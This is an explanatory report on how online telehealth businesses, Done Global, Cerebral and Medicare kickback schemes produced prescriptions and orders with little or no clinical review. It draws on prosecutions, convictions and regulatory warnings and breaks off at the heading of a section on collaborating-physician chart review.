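Someone selling prescription drugs online no longer has to recruit a doctor, as Fuchs did. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) describes companies that supply networks of clinicians under contract and connect websites to pharmacies, so the seller needs only a website and advertising. Customers fill in a short medical history form, a clinician reviews it within minutes or hours, and a pharmacy ships the drug, often on a recurring prescription.

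Elliot Tabibian started his first telehealth site at 18, with no medical qualification. He got the idea from a friend who had paid $200 for a medical marijuana card after a 30-second phone appointment with a doctor. One of his current sites arranges medical exemptions from limits on tinted car windows. It promises a full refund to anyone who does not get an exemption, so it loses the whole fee whenever a clinician refuses. Nelson had the same incentive to approve. A clinician paid a flat fee per review may not have that incentive, though the website still chooses which network to hire.

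Weight-loss drugs made this business much larger. Demand for GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide exceeded supply soon after Wegovy's launch in 2021. During a shortage, compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, can copy an approved product, and telehealth sites sold these copies for much less than the brand-name versions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, which ended the general permission to copy it. But federal law does not treat a compounded drug as a copy if the prescriber determines that a change to it makes a significant difference for an identified patient. Some sites continued to sell "personalised" versions. The clinician's signature now supports both the prescription and the pharmacy's right to make the product, but a clinician who spends a minute on a form has little basis for deciding that a particular patient needs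 a different formula.

Recent federal action has focused more on advertising than on the clinician's review. In July 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $150,000 settlement with NextMed, an online weight-loss company, over allegations of misleading prices, fake reviews and unsupported weight-loss claims. That September the FDA sent warning letters to sellers, including Hims & Hers, about claims implying that their compounded semaglutide was equivalent to the approved drug. A company could correct its advertising without giving its clinicians any more time or information.

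### What a form misses

Chad Wittekind, a primary care provider in Ohio, told Semuels about a patient who got a GLP-1 drug online with a body mass index (BMI) of 18.7. Doctors normally prescribe these drugs for weight loss at a BMI of 30 or above, or 27 with a related health problem. Someone 1.70 metres tall weighs 54 kilograms at a BMI of 18.7 and 87 kilograms at a BMI of 30. If the patient entered their true weight, simple software should have rejected the request. If the patient lied, even a careful clinician could have approved it, but weighing the patient would have revealed the lie.

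Wittekind spent several appointments trying to explain another patient's falling blood pressure. The cause was an erectile-dysfunction drug from a website, which the patient had been too embarrassed to mention. Wittekind would have learned about the new prescription if the website had shared its records with him, but not if its clinician had only given the patient a physical examination.

These anecdotes come from a doctor who sees the failures, so they do not show how common such failures are. The best-known test of commercial telemedicine, published by Adam Schoenfeld and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016, used live visits instead of forms. In it, 67 trained actors with scripted symptoms made 599 visits to eight companies by phone, video or web chat. Clinicians named the correct diagnosis in 77% of visits but followed treatment guidelines in only 54%, with a range of 34% to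 66% across companies. The study predates the weight-loss boom, and without an in-person comparison group it cannot show whether a clinic would have done better. But the differences between companies suggest that requiring a live conversation does not by itself ensure good care.

### The case for prescribing at a distance

The strongest reason to allow remote prescribing is that many patients would otherwise get no treatment. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, said that a patient of his in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours for an appointment, and that people who already hesitate to seek mental health care give up when it becomes harder to get (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*). Embarrassment also deters patients, and some may ask about erectile dysfunction only through a form.

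The DEA cites unpublished data from 258 healthcare organisations, which issued an estimated 44.6 million controlled-substance prescriptions in 2024. More than 7 million of them, about 16%, went to patients without a prior in-person examination. When Medicare's separate telemedicine rules lapsed on September 30, 2025, telemedicine visits in its traditional programme fell by 24% within 17 days. Some patients may have seen a doctor in person instead, so the fall doesn't show how much care was lost.

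These figures support video appointments better than they support forms. Khurana's patient can talk to him, and he can notice if something has changed. Forms are cheaper still and do not require an appointment, and these advantages are most persuasive for drugs with simple, well-understood risks.

### Does an examination secure the doctor's judgment?

Requiring an examination does not guarantee that a doctor will use judgment. Doctors Shakeel Kahn and Bernard Shelton both saw patients in person after the Ryan Haight Act took effect, but ignored what they could have learned from those patients.

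Requiring an in-person visit still limits how many prescriptions a doctor can approve without proper review. A doctor who spends one minute on each form can approve 480 in an eight-hour day. With five-minute visits the limit is 96, and the patients have to live close enough to come. That makes it much harder for one willing doctor to supply the whole country, as Fuchs's doctors nearly could. The extra burden seems justified for opioids, because a careless prescription can kill the patient or supply a dealer, at least if there are exceptions for patients who cannot travel.

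The same requirement would be harder to justify for every contraceptive or hair-loss prescription, because it would also burden careful doctors and the examination might reveal nothing relevant. For weight-loss drugs, a verified weight and a recent medication list from the patient's own doctor would probably prevent more mistakes than a hurried video call. Clinicians also need to be able to refuse a request without losing work, which neither the DEA's new rule nor California's questionnaire law guarantees.

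## How did Done and Cerebral prescribe stimulants at scale?

Done Global and Cerebral sold online mental health care by monthly subscription. Both grew after the DEA waived the requirement for an in-person examination in March 2020, and both pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants such as Adderall, an amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some of Done's clinicians renewed prescriptions in about 30 seconds, often for patients they had never met. In November 2025 a jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody, of illegally distributing drugs. Cerebral had set targets for how often its clinicians prescribed, but it dropped them, cooperated with prosecutors and avoided a trial.

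### How a Done subscription worked

Ruthia He had no medical training. Her company, Done Global, ran the platform, while clinicians contracted with Done Health, a medical corporation that Brody owned on paper. California limits non-doctors' control of medical practices. According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Done Global Telehealth Prosecution Signals Expanded Criminal Risk* (2026), prosecutors argued that Done Health existed largely in name and that management controlled the practice. If so, Brody lent his name to the whole business as well as to individual prescriptions.

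The June 2024 indictment by the U.S. Department of Justice and the DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026), which summarises the trial evidence, describe the same basic process:

1. Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements. Some encouraged people who were merely inattentive, or who had a different mental illness, to think they had ADHD.
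2. The customer paid a monthly fee. Klarity, a competitor, puts it at $199 for the first month and $79 after that, or $1,068 for the first year.
3. A clinician held a first appointment of less than 30 minutes and was under pressure to diagnose ADHD.
4. Each month after that, Done's software generated a message asking for a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription, usually without speaking to the patient.
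5. A pharmacy dispensed the drug, and the patient's insurer often paid for it.

Federal law prohibits refills of Schedule II drugs, so each of these "refills" was legally a new prescription that needed a signature, but Done could automate almost everything else.

### What the clinicians could not see or do

Done limited first appointments to less than half the length of a typical psychiatric examination. The DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* describes this as one of the "hard limits" that Ruthia He and Brody wanted to place on clinical discretion. A short appointment makes it harder to rule out bipolar disorder or anxiety, which stimulants can make worse. Done told outsiders that it needed less time because its intake process had already screened out people who were unlikely to have ADHD. Prosecutors alleged that those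 people could still book an appointment, and that Done limited the information its clinicians received. Done's clinicians therefore had less time with patients because of a screening process that apparently did not work, whereas the automated checks at Pressler and Pressler removed some bad cases before Ralph Gulko saw them.

After the first appointment, Done paid clinicians only for "patient load", the number of patients for whom they wrote prescriptions that month, and nothing for follow-up calls. According to the indictment, Ruthia He wrote that the purpose was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up". Many health plans also pay doctors a fixed amount per patient, but those doctors keep the payment if they decide a patient no longer needs a drug.

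Yina Cruz, a nurse practitioner in New Jersey, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2022 that she made about $20,000 a month from 2,300 patients. Telecare Aware's *Done Global Federal probe expands to five more people* reports that she renewed prescriptions from online forms, sometimes at two a minute. At that speed, she could have renewed all 2,300 in about 19 hours, earning over $1,000 an hour. Calling each patient for 15 minutes a month would have taken 575 hours and cut her pay to about $35 an hour. No clinician can work that many hours in a month, so she had too many patients to follow up with regularly. Done paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month.

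Done automatically sent clinicians a refill request every month, whether or not the patient had asked for the drug. Clinicians therefore lost another source of information, since a patient who has to ask may mention a new symptom, and one who doesn't ask may no longer want the drug. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians authorised refills for people who were in hospital on involuntary psychiatric holds or who had died. A quick renewal is reasonable only if someone made a sound diagnosis and has checked on the patient since.

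Prosecutors also described a "bridge prescription" policy, under which Done transferred patients to clinicians who had never examined them or spoken to them by video. The new clinician signed the prescription based on the previous clinician's diagnosis. If the first clinician had wrongly diagnosed ADHD in a rushed appointment, nobody later in the process was likely to correct the error.

Clinicians who had doubts could do little about them. Ruthia He and Brody refused to hire or fired clinicians who would not go along with the scheme, and they prohibited clinicians from discharging patients. When a clinician denied someone Adderall and the patient complained, Done offered a second opinion. A clinician who refused to prescribe could be fired, and the patient could still get the drug. Three mothers testified that they had tried desperately to warn Done to stop prescribing to their children.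 In such cases the company had information a careful clinician would want, but its rules prevented the clinician from acting on it by discharging the patient.

### Brody's 394,324 pills

Brody personally prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 Done members. That is about 60 pills per person, a month's supply for someone who takes two a day. According to the DEA, he never evaluated any of these members or reviewed any of their records.

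Brody admitted that a refill took him only 30 seconds. At that rate, writing one 60-pill prescription for each of the 6,559 people would have taken him about 55 hours. If he wrote 30-pill prescriptions, he would have needed about 13,100 prescriptions and 110 hours. Spending ten minutes on each person would have taken nearly 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

Brody told Ruthia He that his dream job would let him make money "WITHOUT EVER HAVING TO SEE OR TALK TO THE PATIENT[s]". More time would have helped only if he had used it to open the records.

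Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew the prescriptions were improper, and their own words made that much easier. Brody called Done's practices "on the edge" of the law and compared its prescribers to Santa Claus handing out candy. When one prescriber worried about legality, he told her to prescribe "no matter what and not worry about going to jail". Clinical leaders warned both defendants of "legal consequences". Ruthia He told staff who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested. Even if she was joking, the remark suggests she knew arrest was possible.

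### How Done got past pharmacies and insurers

Before paying for a drug, insurers often require a "prior authorisation" request that explains why the patient needs it. Done's requests falsely stated that its clinicians followed the standard diagnostic criteria for ADHD, used urine drug screens and had already tried non-stimulant drugs without success. An insurer that relied on the form had no independent information about the patient, much like the insurers that received Adrian Talbot's "complete assessment" forms.

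Pharmacies were a stronger check. National chains began blocking Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, and Ruthia He and Brody responded with false claims about the company's compliance measures. By 2023 some pharmacies were refusing prescriptions from clinicians at Done Health. Prosecutors allege that Done Global then set up a Florida practice, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the block (U.S. Department of Justice, *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*). The block had evidently hurt Done enough to make a new company worthwhile, but it applied only to the company's name, so Done could avoid it by registering another one.

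### The convictions and the sentences

Judge Charles Breyer refused Ruthia He's request to dismiss the charges in January 2025 because he thought the indictment gave her adequate notice of the accusations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Fails to Beat ADHD Drug Charges Ahead of Trial* (2025). On November 18, 2025, a San Francisco jury convicted her and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distribution, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted her of conspiring to obstruct justice.

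On July 7, 2026, Breyer sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. HMP Global Learning Network's *Former Done Global CEO, Clinical President Sentenced in Telehealth Adderall Fraud Case* reports eight years for He and six and a half for Brody, but the official announcements all give six and two. Each distribution count carried up to 20 years. Both sentences were shorter than the 87 months Talbot received for a clinic that supplied far fewer pills, although its patients got opioids, which are more likely to kill than stimulants.

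Published totals for the case also differ, partly because they measure different things. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) has nearly the same text as the DEA's announcement but a different dollar figure in its headline.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 million pills | Adderall and other stimulants that Done arranged | 2024 indictment |
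| Over 37 million pills | Adderall | 2026 sentencing announcements |
| Over $100 million | Done's revenue | 2024 indictment |
| $90 million | The "scheme", without a breakdown | IRS headline |
| Over $14 million | Payments by insurers for the drugs | 2024 indictment and 2025 conviction announcement |
| $12.3 million | Payments by insurers for the drugs | 2026 sentencing announcements |

Each of the four distribution counts concerned a single prescription written between October 2020 and October 2022, and Brody had signed two of those prescriptions. The verdict establishes that all four were unlawful and that the defendants conspired to issue others. The jury did not decide how many of the patients who received the 37 million pills needed them, and some of Done's customers surely had ADHD.

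Stempel reports that Brody's lawyer, Valery Nechay, told Reuters after the verdict that Brody might appeal. In December 2025 a grand jury also indicted Done Global itself and Mindful Mental Wellness, on charges that are still allegations. Fierce Healthcare's *Digital health company Done indicted on alleged $100M illegal Adderall distribution scheme* cites a Bloomberg Law report that settlement talks failed both before and after the trial.

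### The nurse practitioners who signed

Prosecutors charged people who signed Done's prescriptions as well as those who ran the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yina Elizabeth Cruz* (2024) dates from February 2024, four months before the indictment of Ruthia He and Brody. It accuses Cruz of signing monthly prescriptions without determining whether patients needed them, some for patients she had never seen, including people in states where she had no licence to prescribe these drugs. The government sought at least $70,798.65 from her, about three and a half months' pay at the rate she had described to the *Journal*.

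California Insider's *4 More Charged in Connection With Alleged Adderall Prescription Scheme* names company executive Riley Levy, Texas doctor Christopher Lucchese, and California nurse practitioner Katrina Pratcher as defendants alongside Cruz. Telecare Aware adds Erin Kim, a Florida nurse practitioner who prescribed more than 1.5 million pills from 2021 and earned over $800,000, or roughly 53 cents a pill.

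It seems fair to hold these clinicians responsible, since each had the training to know what they could not learn from a monthly form. But Done had many clinicians and could recruit more, so charging a few of them would probably not have stopped the arrangement. Ruthia He and Brody could have ended it for everyone by changing how Done paid clinicians.

### Cerebral's prescribing targets

Cerebral treated hundreds of thousands of patients for conditions including depression and anxiety. It added ADHD treatment in February 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* describes what the company later admitted.

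From May 2021 to May 2022, Cerebral tried to get clinicians to prescribe medication to 95% of new patients whose subscription plan included it, after a 30-minute first visit. Cerebral knew that this target had no basis in medical research, that clinicians could have good reasons to wait before prescribing, and that the target might encourage unnecessary prescriptions. It still reviewed each clinician's prescribing rate and paid supervisors bonuses for raising those rates.

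Patients who had signed up for medication probably needed it more often than other people, so a high prescribing rate is not suspicious by itself. A clinician who refuses one patient in 20 may be using good judgment. But Cerebral set the proportion before anyone had met the patients, and a refusal rate that management holds down is not evidence of careful review. The prescribing rate stopped rising after December 2021, which could mean that clinicians resisted or that they were already close to the target.

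Cerebral also planned to have clinicians prescribe stimulants to all or nearly all patients whose only diagnosed condition was ADHD. It regularly audited clinicians' ADHD prescribing and considered giving "flags" and "strikes" to those who missed this target. Stimulants are a standard treatment for ADHD, so the target was medically less strange than it sounds. But some patients don't want a stimulant, and others may sell it, a risk clinicians had raised with management. Cerebral did not consult its clinical advisory board before it began campaigning to raise either rate.

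Cerebral also paid clinicians $10 to check a state database of controlled-substance prescriptions before prescribing to an ADHD patient. Prosecutors treated the fee as an incentive to prescribe stimulants because Cerebral paid it only when the patient had ADHD. The checks are a safeguard, though, and paying for them could be a sensible way to make sure they happen. Ten dollars also seems a weak incentive compared with Done's pay, which stopped if the clinician stopped prescribing.

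Cerebral's other controls were poor. It had thousands of duplicate accounts, and at least one patient got stimulants from several of its clinicians after the company had flagged the patient for misusing them. Until 2022, drug-seeking patients who were refused could also ask for a different clinician, so, as at Done, a refusal might only send the patient to another clinician.

### Why Cerebral avoided prosecution

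In November 2024 Cerebral signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to bring charges if a company meets certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) required Cerebral to forfeit $3,652,000, the department's estimate of the proceeds from the additional ADHD business. Prosecutors also set a fine of $2,922,000 but deferred it for the agreement's 30-month term because Cerebral could not afford it. They will waive the fine unless Cerebral breaks the agreement or its finances improve. Cerebral admitted to facts that amounted to potential violations of drug law, specifically "attempted distribution of controlled substances".

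Cerebral had not reported itself, but it acted early. It dismissed its chief executive in May 2022, stopped using the prescribing targets, and stopped prescribing controlled substances in October 2022. Prosecutors gave it credit for these steps and for cooperating, and decided that it did not need an outside monitor. According to Done's indictment, another telehealth company, apparently Cerebral, announced in May 2022 that it would stop writing new ADHD prescriptions, on the same day that news broke of its grand jury subpoena. Done was under similar scrutiny but carried on. After it received its own subpoena that September, Ruthia He told employees to use encrypted messaging apps, deleted documents and moved operations to China.

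Cerebral's cooperation probably explains only part of why it was treated more leniently than Done, because the two companies' conduct also differed. Cerebral's admissions mostly concern pressure on clinicians who met their patients, while Done's system let clinicians prescribe without any patient contact.

A Federal Trade Commission order cost Cerebral more than the prescribing case did. The Markup's *Cerebral to Pay $7 Million Fine and Limit Health Data Use* (2024) reports that the company agreed to refund $5.1 million over a misleading cancellation process and pay a penalty of about $2 million. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had shared patients' health information with advertisers and made subscriptions hard to cancel. Its former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, did not join that settlement. The order did not address how long clinicians spent with patients or whether they could refuse to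 prescribe.

### The case for Done's clinicians and executives

Nechay told Reuters that Brody had spent his life caring for patients and "expanding access for treatment of ADHD", had not intended to break the law, and had become a scapegoat. Someone with ADHD who could not find a local psychiatrist might have done well with a short video appointment and regular medication, and closing such a service could harm that person. When prosecutors announced the indictment of Done Global, they directed patients to a government health advisory warning that people who lose access to prescription stimulants may face a higher risk of injury and overdose. But prosecutors also argued that Done's unnecessary prescriptions worsened the 2022 Adderall shortage, making it harder for other people with ADHD to fill their own.

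Done could also point out that the pandemic waiver allowed a clinician to prescribe Adderall after a video call, and Ropes & Gray notes that prosecutors did not argue that telemedicine or the waiver was itself unlawful. That is a good defence of remote first appointments but not of Brody's refills, because the waiver required live audio-video communication and a legitimate medical purpose, and he had no contact with the patients. A shortage of psychiatrists also does not explain why Done would forbid its clinicians to discharge a patient whose family reported psychosis.

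The broader worry is that prosecutors could use common clinic practices, such as standard protocols, limits on appointment times and automatic reminders, as evidence of drug dealing. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* warns companies that a clinician's signature on every prescription may not protect them if the platform's design prevents individual assessment. An honest company might find it hard to tell whether its design does that. In Done's case, though, the jury had evidence beyond the design, including the defendants' messages and the warnings they had ignored.

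### Proof from the company's own records

In the older pill-mill cases, prosecutors often relied on patients and undercover visitors to describe what happened in the examination room. Done and Cerebral worked through software, which left a much fuller record. Prosecutors could count the pills Brody had prescribed to people he never evaluated, and Cerebral had measured its own clinicians' prescribing rates. Such records can show that a signatory never opened a file, but not that someone who opened it thought about the contents. The company also controls these records. Ruthia He was convicted of obstruction for trying to destroy some of them, but a more careful company might keep fewer incriminating records from the start.

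These records also helped prosecutors build a case against the people who had designed the work. Ruthia He was not a clinician and could not sign prescriptions, yet her sentence was three times as long as Brody's. Her punishment partly answers the objection that liability for sign-off falls on someone with little control over volume or pay. Her obstruction conviction probably accounts for some of the difference, so we cannot tell from the sentences exactly how the judge weighed designing the system against signing prescriptions within it.

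News organisations reported in March 2022 that Done made stimulants too easy to obtain, but prosecutors did not charge its founder until June 2024. According to Ropes & Gray, the later indictment of the company alleges that the violations continued until February 2025, eight months after the founder's arrest.

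## Why did doctors sign Medicare orders for patients they had never met?

Done's patients had signed up for treatment, but in another group of telemedicine schemes, under way by 2017, call centres talked elderly people into accepting back braces and genetic tests. Doctors who had never met these people signed the orders. The organisers could do almost everything else themselves, but they needed a doctor's signature. The bills went to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Prosecutors put the losses in the billions of dollars.

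### Why Medicare wants an order

Medicare covers a brace or a laboratory test only if the patient needs it, and it relies on a doctor or another authorised practitioner to say so. A company that sells knee braces can find the patient and fill in the paperwork, but it cannot properly bill Medicare without an order. Laboratories need one too. *Nationwide Genetic Testing Fraud*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), describes recruiters who persuaded patients to take a genetic test and then paid a doctor to sign off on it so that a laboratory would process it.

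This arrangement makes sense only if the practitioner has no stake in the sale. The federal anti-kickback statute therefore makes it a crime to pay or accept money for ordering anything that a federal health programme covers. According to HHS-OIG's *Special Fraud Alert* (2022), each violation carries up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The schemes paid practitioners to sign orders in bulk because signatures were harder to get than lists of phone numbers or order forms.

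### From the call centre to the claim

The Justice Department's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy* describes how telemedicine companies paid doctors to sign orders after a brief phone call with the patient, or no contact at all. The orders were generated by Power Mobility Doctor Rx, or DMERx, an internet platform run by Gary Cox. Misleading mailers, television advertisements and offshore call centres persuaded hundreds of thousands of Medicare patients to hand over personal details and accept braces, pain creams and other items they didn't need. Cox connected suppliers, pharmacies and marketers who wanted signed orders with the telemedicine companies, which provided them for a kickback. The supplier or pharmacy then billed Medicare, and Cox and his partners took payment for arranging the deal.

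Sometimes the order was written before any doctor had heard of the patient. According to the Justice Department, a Connecticut marketer named Foote bought "leads" that included pre-written doctors' orders from overseas telemarketers. He then paid telemedicine companies, which supplied the doctors.

The orders from DMERx also falsely stated that the doctors had examined and treated the patient. A call centre pushed an undercover agent posing as a Medicare patient into accepting several braces, and a doctor then signed orders reporting in-person tests that are impossible to perform remotely, according to the Justice Department's *National Fraud Enforcement Division's Healthcare Fraud Unit Secures Six Trial Convictions* (2026). Cox and his partners edited the orders to remove what one of them called "dangerous words", which might have led Medicare to audit the suppliers.

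A jury convicted Cox in June 2025, and he received 15 years in prison. In 2026, another jury convicted Brett Blackman, whose company owned DMERx. SMP Resource Center's *CEO Sentenced for $1 Billion Conspiracy* reports that Gregory Schreck, a vice president, pleaded guilty. Suppliers and pharmacies had used the platform's orders to bill more than $1 billion. At Cox's sentencing, the Justice Department said that Medicare and other insurers had paid over $360 million of this. After Blackman's trial, it said that Medicare had paid over $450 million. The court ordered Cox to repay $452 million.

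### What a signature was worth

Reinaldo Wilson owned two telemedicine companies in Bayonne, New Jersey, between 2017 and 2019, and paid medical providers kickbacks to sign brace orders, according to the Justice Department. HHS-OIG's *Telemedicine Company Owner Sentenced to 7 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that his providers ordered four or more braces each for over 3,000 patients, and ten or more for more than 40 of them. Wilson and others billed Medicare over $56 million, and Medicare paid over $27.9 million.

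The sums for a single doctor were smaller. Adarsh Gupta signed brace prescriptions for more than 2,900 patients, and suppliers used them to bill $5.4 million, according to the Justice Department. That is about $1,860 per patient. If Medicare paid the same share of the billed amount as in Wilson's case, it paid roughly $930 per patient, which had to cover the braces, the call centre, the telemedicine company and Gupta. He prescribed four braces after one call that lasted just over a minute.

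Scott Roethle, another doctor, took hundreds of thousands of dollars in kickbacks for orders covering thousands of patients. He received three years in prison and had to repay $8.3 million, according to SMP Resource Center's *Doctor Sentenced for Brace Fraud*. Even kickbacks close to $1 million would be less than an eighth of that repayment. So a doctor's fee could be small compared with the claims it made possible and still pay very well for the time involved.

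Money may not have been the only reason doctors signed. HHS-OIG found that telemedicine companies often told practitioners they did not need to contact the patient, and described the fee as payment for a "review" or "consult". A doctor who reads charts for a living might not have found this strange at first, but the companies' account should have become harder to believe once nearly every chart led to an order for the same product.

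### Brace Yourself and Double Helix

On April 9, 2019, in Operation Brace Yourself, federal prosecutors charged 24 people over the brace schemes and an alleged $1.2 billion in losses, and agents carried out more than 80 searches, according to HHS-OIG's *Federal Indictments & Law Enforcement Actions* (2019). The same day, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, took action against 130 equipment suppliers that had billed more than $1.7 billion and received over $900 million.

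Operation Double Helix followed in September and targeted genetic tests for cancer risk. HHS-OIG's *Federal Law Enforcement Action Involving Fraudulent Genetic Testing Results in Charges* (2019) reports 35 defendants and $2.1 billion in billing. The Justice Department alleged that the defendants paid doctors to order tests for people the doctors had never seen and had spoken to only briefly by phone, if at all. As part of the operation, prosecutors in southern Georgia charged 19 people over what the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nineteen defendants charged in largest healthcare fraud scheme in Southern District history* (2019) describes as trafficking in orders and prescriptions.

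Only three of the 24 defendants in Brace Yourself and ten of the 35 in Double Helix were licensed medical professionals. Prosecutors apparently concentrated on the owners and marketers, who could replace any doctor who stopped signing.

### The inspector general's warning signs

HHS-OIG published its alert to practitioners in July 2022, after dozens of investigations. On the same day, the Justice Department announced charges against 36 people in 13 federal districts, according to Jones Walker's *OIG Special Fraud Alert*. The alert lists seven signs that an arrangement with a telemedicine company may be fraudulent:

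- The company or a marketer found the patients, for example through a call centre or advertisements for free or cheap items.
- The practitioner has too little contact with patients, or information about them, to judge what they need.
- Pay depends on how many items the practitioner orders, even if the company calls it a fee per record reviewed.
- The company serves only patients in federal health programmes and accepts no other insurance.
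- The company says it does not serve such patients, but may bill those programmes anyway.
- The company offers a single product or class of products.
- The company does not expect anyone to follow up with patients, or withholds the information needed to do so.

The worst problem was probably a lack of information. Some companies sent doctors "medical records" that contained only basic personal details or a history that looked like a template. Even an honest doctor could not have learned more about the patient's knee by spending an hour on such a file.

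HHS-OIG also looks at whether a practitioner's pay actually rises with the number of orders, because the wording of a fee can hide how it works. It stresses that no single sign proves wrongdoing and that many practitioners use telehealth properly.

The 2022 warning came late for many doctors, but HHS-OIG had issued earlier ones. In January 1999 it published an alert about doctors' liability for certifying medical equipment, and its *Special Fraud Alerts, Bulletins, and Other Guidance* lists another from 2010 about telemarketing by equipment suppliers.

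### Fraud, false statements and an acquittal

As in the opioid cases, carelessness alone does not make a doctor guilty of health care fraud. Prosecutors had strong evidence that Gupta knew what he was doing. He had prescribed a knee brace for a patient whose legs had been amputated, and his prescriptions stated that he had diagnosed patients and had a care plan for them, which he could not have done in such short calls. A jury convicted him of three counts of fraud and two of making false statements. The evidence against Alexander Baldonado, a New York doctor, was even more direct. HomeCare's *Alexander Baldonado was found guilty of submitting fraudulent Medicare claims* describes an undercover video of him taking a large sum of cash for signed prescriptions.

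The case of Sudipta Mazumder, a doctor in Charlotte, North Carolina, was less clear. She signed brace orders for a telemedicine provider in 2019. The O&P EDGE's *Doctor Guilty in DME Scheme* (2023) reports that a jury acquitted her of two counts of health care fraud but convicted her of six counts of making false statements. Her lawyer argued that the equipment companies had deceived her and everyone else. According to Law360's *USA v. Mazumder*, the trial judge upheld the convictions in January 2024 because a reasonable jury could find that she had signed the orders without reviewing them.

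Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but this one makes sense if they thought Mazumder knew her orders were untrue and doubted that she meant to cheat Medicare. A doctor can be deceived about who is paying whom and still know that they have not read a chart. If an order states what the doctor did, prosecutors can therefore try to prove that the doctor knew the statement was false, even when they cannot show that the doctor understood the scheme. New York's foreclosure affirmation also specified what the lawyer had to have done.

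In June 2026 Judge Cogburn sentenced Mazumder to supervised release instead of the prison time prosecutors had requested, according to Hoodline's *Charlotte Doc Dodges Prison in $11 Million Medicare Scam* (2026). A sentencing memorandum said she had already lost her career and her Medicare privileges. In the same federal district, a jury convicted Colby Joyner, a physician assistant, of fraud and of making six false statements, the Justice Department announced.

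In 2021, a jury acquitted Ray Ng, a Dallas-area podiatrist, of all charges. Prosecutors had accused him of joining a scheme in which laboratories paid more than $28 million to people who steered genetic tests to them. He was the only one of a dozen people indicted whom a jury found not guilty, according to *Paul Coggins' Client, Alone, Acquitted in $28M Medicare Fraud* (Tomaso, 2021). Because his case was about bribery, the verdict offers little guidance on how carefully a doctor must review an order. It does show that a doctor's presence in a large network of alleged kickbacks is not enough to convict.

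### Can Medicare check the claim instead?

Publicity about the arrests evidently did not stop everyone from signing orders after Brace Yourself, the 2019 action against 130 suppliers that had billed $1.7 billion. Foote's scheme ran from December 2017 to March 2021, almost two years past the action. Muna Orra, an Ohio doctor, signed pre-filled orders for braces and genetic tests from February 2018 to September 2021 without meaningfully reviewing patients' records, according to Becker's *Physician fraud roundup*. She received five years' probation.

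In June 2025 the government announced charges against 324 people over an alleged $14.6 billion in health care fraud of all kinds. CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) attributes $1.17 billion of this, about 8%, to 49 defendants in telemedicine and genetic-testing cases. In a much larger case, Operation Gold Rush, a group allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to bill Medicare $10.6 billion.

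Gold Rush is the best evidence for checking payments. Analysts noticed the unusual billing, and CMS held back 99% of the $4.45 billion Medicare was due to pay, leaving about $41 million that was paid. No one had to judge a doctor's honesty to do this. Holding back Medicare's money did not protect the private insurers that supplement it, which paid about $900 million. Medicare did worse in another 2025 case, in which defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. Medicare and private Medicare Advantage plans paid $418 million of the $703 million billed.

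The 2026 action was broader, with charges against 455 people, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims. CMS suspended 1,079 providers and revoked the billing privileges of 1,403, according to the Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). One defendant, the office manager Brenda Lopez, allegedly forged four medical providers' signatures on laboratory orders, some for patients who had already died. The laboratory billed $9.1 million, and Medicare paid $2.1 million. If the charges are true, better conduct by doctors would not have prevented the forgeries, but checking the orders against death records might have caught some of them.

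California's Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, suspended the rule that providers must get approval before dispensing certain drugs while it moved to a new payment system. The Justice Department's *Case Summaries* (2026) describes an alleged scheme that exploited the suspension by billing tens of millions of dollars a month for unnecessary drugs, including a vitamin available over the counter. Medi-Cal paid about $179 million of the $269 million billed. The scheme still used prescriptions, and a nurse practitioner was allegedly among the participants, so the prescriber's signature was a poor substitute for prior approval.

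Prior approval helps only if the payer checks something the seller did not write. Insurers received false approval forms from Done and from Adrian Talbot's clinic. Extra checks also delay patients' care, and a payment hold can ruin an honest supplier before anyone clears it. Medicare could reduce these harms by checking its own records first. A doctor who orders braces for 2,900 people but has never billed for seeing most of them would stand out. Some of those patients may have paid for a visit another way, so the mismatch would not prove fraud, but it would be a reason to ask for the charts before paying.

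## Does chart review by a collaborating physician supervise a nurse practitioner?

A doctor who oversees a nurse practitioner can often leave nine in ten charts unread and still comply with the law, whereas ordering braces without reading the patients' charts puts a doctor at risk of prosecution. Some states set the share of the nurse's charts that the doctor must review, and others let the doctor and the nurse choose it.

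### What a collaboration agreement requires

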